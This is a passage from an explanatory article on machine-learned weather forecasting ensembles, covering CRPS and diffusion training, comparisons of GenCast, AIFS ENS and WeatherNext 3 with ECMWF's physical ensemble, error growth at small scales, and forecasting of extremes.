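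$$\langle|f(x)-y|^2\rangle.$$

The best prediction under this loss is the average of the possible next states, which causes the smoothing described earlier.

GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, uses diffusion instead. During training, a network $D$ receives the next state with random noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$ added to it, and learns to recover the original:

$$\langle|D(y+\sigma n,\sigma,x)-y|^2\rangle.$$

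To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. While the noise is strong, the best estimate is still an average over many possible states. Each removal narrows the possibilities, so the result is one sharp weather map. Starting from different noise gives another ensemble member. The disadvantage is that each forecast step needs many runs of the network.

The third method trains on the CRPS and needs only one run per step. The network receives random noise as an extra input, so two runs from the same state give two different forecasts, $f_1$ and $f_2$. For each variable at each place, the loss is

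$$\tfrac12\bigl(|f_1-y|+|f_2-y|\bigr)-\tfrac12|f_1-f_2|.$$

This is the "fair" CRPS. The ordinary score for two members has ¼ instead of ½ in the last term, which would reward an ensemble for being too narrow. The fair loss is zero if $y$ lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance from $y$ to the nearer one. Spreading the forecasts far apart does not lower the average loss, because both often fall on the same side of $y$, and then the nearer one is still far away.

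With two ensemble members, the fair score gives zero loss if one forecast is exactly right, however far the other is from the truth. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, therefore combined 95 per cent of the fair score with 5 per cent of the ordinary one. The stray forecast then adds 0.0125 times its distance from the truth to the loss, a small penalty but enough to discourage such forecasts.

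Scoring each place separately also leaves the relationships between places unconstrained. In WeatherNext 3, individual ensemble members show faint hexagonal patterns from the network's internal grid. In its station forecasts, one member may be too warm over the whole globe for six hours and too cold for the next six. These errors largely disappear from the ensemble median at each place, but they matter to anyone who uses a single member as a weather map.

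Models trained on squared error can still produce a fairly good ensemble if researchers randomly perturb the network's weights. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) compared such ensembles with the CRPS-trained AIFS on a skill score that is 0 for climatology and 1 for a perfect forecast. After ten days, the perturbed AIFS scored only 0.036 lower than the CRPS-trained version, and a perturbed GraphCast scored 0.089 lower. The perturbed ensembles did worse mainly on spread and on how variables change together.

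### Learned ensembles against the ECMWF ensemble

GenCast was the first fully learned ensemble to beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on nearly every measure. ECMWF then developed AIFS-CRPS, which became operational as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025, with 51 members (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson (2025) compared AIFS ENS with the physical ensemble over a full year in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

| Learned ensemble | Test period | Lead times | Result against ECMWF's physical ensemble |
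|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2019 | up to 15 days | better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, level and lead time |
| AIFS-CRPS | February–September 2024 | 1–15 days | 5–20% better for most variables above the surface |
| AIFS ENS | March 2024–March 2025 | 1–15 days | up to 25% better above the surface |
| Sonny-ENS | 2022 | 1–10 days | CRPS 8.3% lower, averaged over seven variables |

The physical ensemble was still better than AIFS ENS at forecasting wind near the ground when checked against weather stations, rain in the second half of the forecast, and temperature at 100 hPa. ECMWF upgraded AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026, replacing its loss with one that scores forecasts at several spatial scales and adding a higher level in the stratosphere.

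WeatherNext 3 is the most accurate of the systems compared here. In 2024 its medium-range CRPS above the surface was about 5 per cent lower than WeatherNext 2's, a gain of roughly six hours in lead time. Rasp and colleagues also compared it with the upgraded AIFS ENS from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Above the surface, its CRPS was about 10 per cent lower in the first week of the forecasts. Six weeks is a short test, but the difference appeared for every variable.

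Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September, Google's system had also predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than all other publicly available models in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. NOAA has run its own learned models operationally since December 2025, including an ensemble that it combines with its physical ensemble.

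The starting states and the data used as truth can change these scores as much as the model does. Cheon started Sonny-ENS from ERA5 and also scored it against ERA5, but ECMWF's ensemble started from operational analyses. When Sonny-ENS started from an operational analysis, its CRPS rose by 9 to 14 per cent on day 1, but by less than 1.5 per cent after day 10. In 2020, the version of GenCast started from ERA5 scored 2.8 per cent better than Sonny-ENS, while the operational version scored about 5 per cent worse. The two versions therefore differ by about 8 per cent, which is as much as the gap between Sonny-ENS and ECMWF's ensemble.

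### Bias, random error and spread

A lower CRPS does not show whether bias or random error has fallen. Lang and Magnusson attribute the gains of AIFS ENS to reductions in both, but give no separate figures. AIFS ENS has biases that the physical model does not. After about a week, its near-surface temperatures sometimes become much too cold at high altitudes and around the Red Sea. In deserts it produces traces of rain, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours, which add up over longer periods.

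Lang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error more clearly in forecasts of weekly averages up to 46 days ahead. They ran eight-member ensembles from 260 starting dates between 2018 and 2022. They scored AIFS-CRPS and the physical model on their raw forecasts, and also on how each forecast differed from its own model's average for that time of year and lead time, which removes most of the bias.

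In the raw forecasts, AIFS-CRPS was better than the physical model for many variables in the lower atmosphere, especially in the tropics. With the bias removed, it was still considerably better for many variables two to three weeks ahead, so its random error was smaller too. At longer lead times the bias-corrected forecasts were about equal, though AIFS-CRPS was slightly worse in the tropics in week 6. Its advantage in the raw forecasts at those lead times therefore came mostly from a smaller bias, and weather services can also correct the physical model's bias by subtracting its mean error.

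The spread of AIFS ENS was larger than the error of its mean for many variables above the surface. Its members started from the same perturbed states as the physical ensemble. ECMWF had enlarged these perturbations to suit the physical model's larger errors, so they were probably too large for AIFS. Polichtchouk and colleagues found that the learned ensemble's extra spread relative to the physical ensemble was in features smaller than about 2,000 km. Sonny-ENS had nearly the right spread, 0.99 times its error on average. WeatherNext 3 had too little spread in its forecasts of cyclone strength and size, perhaps because the larger network had overfitted the storms in its training data.

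### What happens to tiny starting errors

In physical models, very small errors grow fastest, starting in showers and thunderstorms. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces this growth. Its errors doubled in about a day, as Vonich and Hakim note, but the rapid early growth at small scales was missing. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Selz and Craig found the same fault in GenCast, a newer generative model, and in NeuralGCM, which is only partly learned.

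Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined 50-member ensembles from GenCast, AIFS ENS, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM, all started on 26 June 2021, in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). In features of about 4,000 km and larger, the spread grew at a realistic rate in all four. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM's spread began more than ten times too small and stayed too small, although a physical model would have amplified it quickly. The other three began with their spread already saturated at that scale, so the experiment provides little evidence about how tiny errors develop in them. It also covers only one starting date.

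Google's NeuralGCM calculates the large-scale flow from physical equations and uses a network for smaller processes such as clouds. Chen and colleagues found that this made the transfer of energy from small to large scales more realistic than in the fully learned models. But NeuralGCM had too little energy in features smaller than about 600 km, probably because its solver filters them and its training loss excluded the smallest scales. Its forecasts are also no better than those of the best learned models. In forecasts for 2020, Sonny-ENS had a CRPS 2.4 per cent lower over the 76 combinations of variable and lead time that NeuralGCM provides.

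Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing error growth to the training data. They trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss on a Lorenz system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Some were trained only on the slow variables at long intervals, much as a weather model is trained only on coarse maps every few hours. Their errors grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on the size of the errors. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the fast growth, but its errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large. The networks trained on coarse data had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the error growth they cause.

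The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously. The 24-hour network's forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days, but tiny errors grew slowly. With the 1-hour network, tiny errors grew rapidly, but forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

Part of that loss may come from errors the 1-hour network adds itself, since it takes 24 times as many steps. Its spread at the smallest scales also exceeded real variability, and the fastest growth was not always where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore do not claim that it reproduces the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz experiment is better evidence, because networks trained only on the slow variables kept their slow error growth even with the shortest time step.

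A network trained on ERA5 to predict past weather from the present made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for one that predicted the future. A physical model run backwards fails almost at once, because damping turns into growth. In the 1963 Lorenz system, for example, the Lyapunov exponent of −14.6 would become +14.6, and errors would grow by a factor of $e$ every 0.07 time units. Learned models can predict backwards, which is further evidence that they have learned a smoother system than the real one.

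This makes learned models unsuitable for estimating the intrinsic limit of predictability. Errors in these models grow at the same rate however small the errors are, which implies no limit to what better observations could achieve. GraphCast produced skilful forecasts beyond 30 days from optimised starting states, and partly for this reason Vonich and Hakim suggested that fast error growth at small scales may affect large-scale weather only weakly. But in the Lorenz test, the fast variables controlled error growth in the slow ones, and the coarse networks still failed to reproduce this effect. Slow error growth in a learned model is therefore not evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

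For daily forecasts the fault matters less, because starting errors of realistic size grow at similar rates in learned and physical models.

### Extremes and climates outside the training data

A learned model may fail in weather unlike anything in its training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this by retraining FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or stronger. The retrained model predicted ordinary weather as well as before, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, who include Sun, call this transfer between regions "translocation".

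This may explain some successes with local records. England had its first recorded temperatures above 40 °C on 19 July 2022. Five days earlier, the forecasts from Sonny-ENS, whose training data ended in 2018, averaged 7.7 °C above normal for England and northern France. The actual figure was 9.35 °C, within the forecasts' range of 4.1 to 12.1 °C. But temperatures above 40 °C are common elsewhere, so this was an easier test than the one with cyclones.

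Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that ECMWF's physical model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned model. The learned models produce single, smoothed forecasts, and a test on record events alone penalises such forecasts, so the result may not apply equally to generative ensembles.

ECMWF's developers say learned models have given useful forecasts of many extreme events, but their own examples are mixed. During a heatwave in France in April 2025, AIFS ENS was closer to the observed temperatures than the physical ensemble. Two weeks earlier, when up to 446 mm of rain fell in a day in the southern Alps, both ensembles predicted too little and AIFS ENS was further off. Lang and Magnusson think its coarser grid, 30 km instead of 9 km, was one reason. Google's evaluation of WeatherNext 3 doesn't show how well the model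 forecasts heavy rain, because it only covers amounts up to 4 mm in six hours.

A warmer climate is a harder test than a single extreme because the average state also changes. Developers can keep retraining daily forecast models on recent data. Google trained the operational WeatherNext 3 on data up to June 2026, so its training data cover a climate very close to the one it forecasts. No such data exist for a projection decades ahead. NeuralGCM's developers reported in 2024 that the model followed the observed climate for decades when sea-surface temperatures were prescribed, but that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

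Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect the coarse training data to matter most in such long simulations. They cite idealised experiments in which learned models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to a change in external conditions. A model with this fault could still make good ten-day forecasts, because each forecast starts from a recent analysis that already contains the warming so far.
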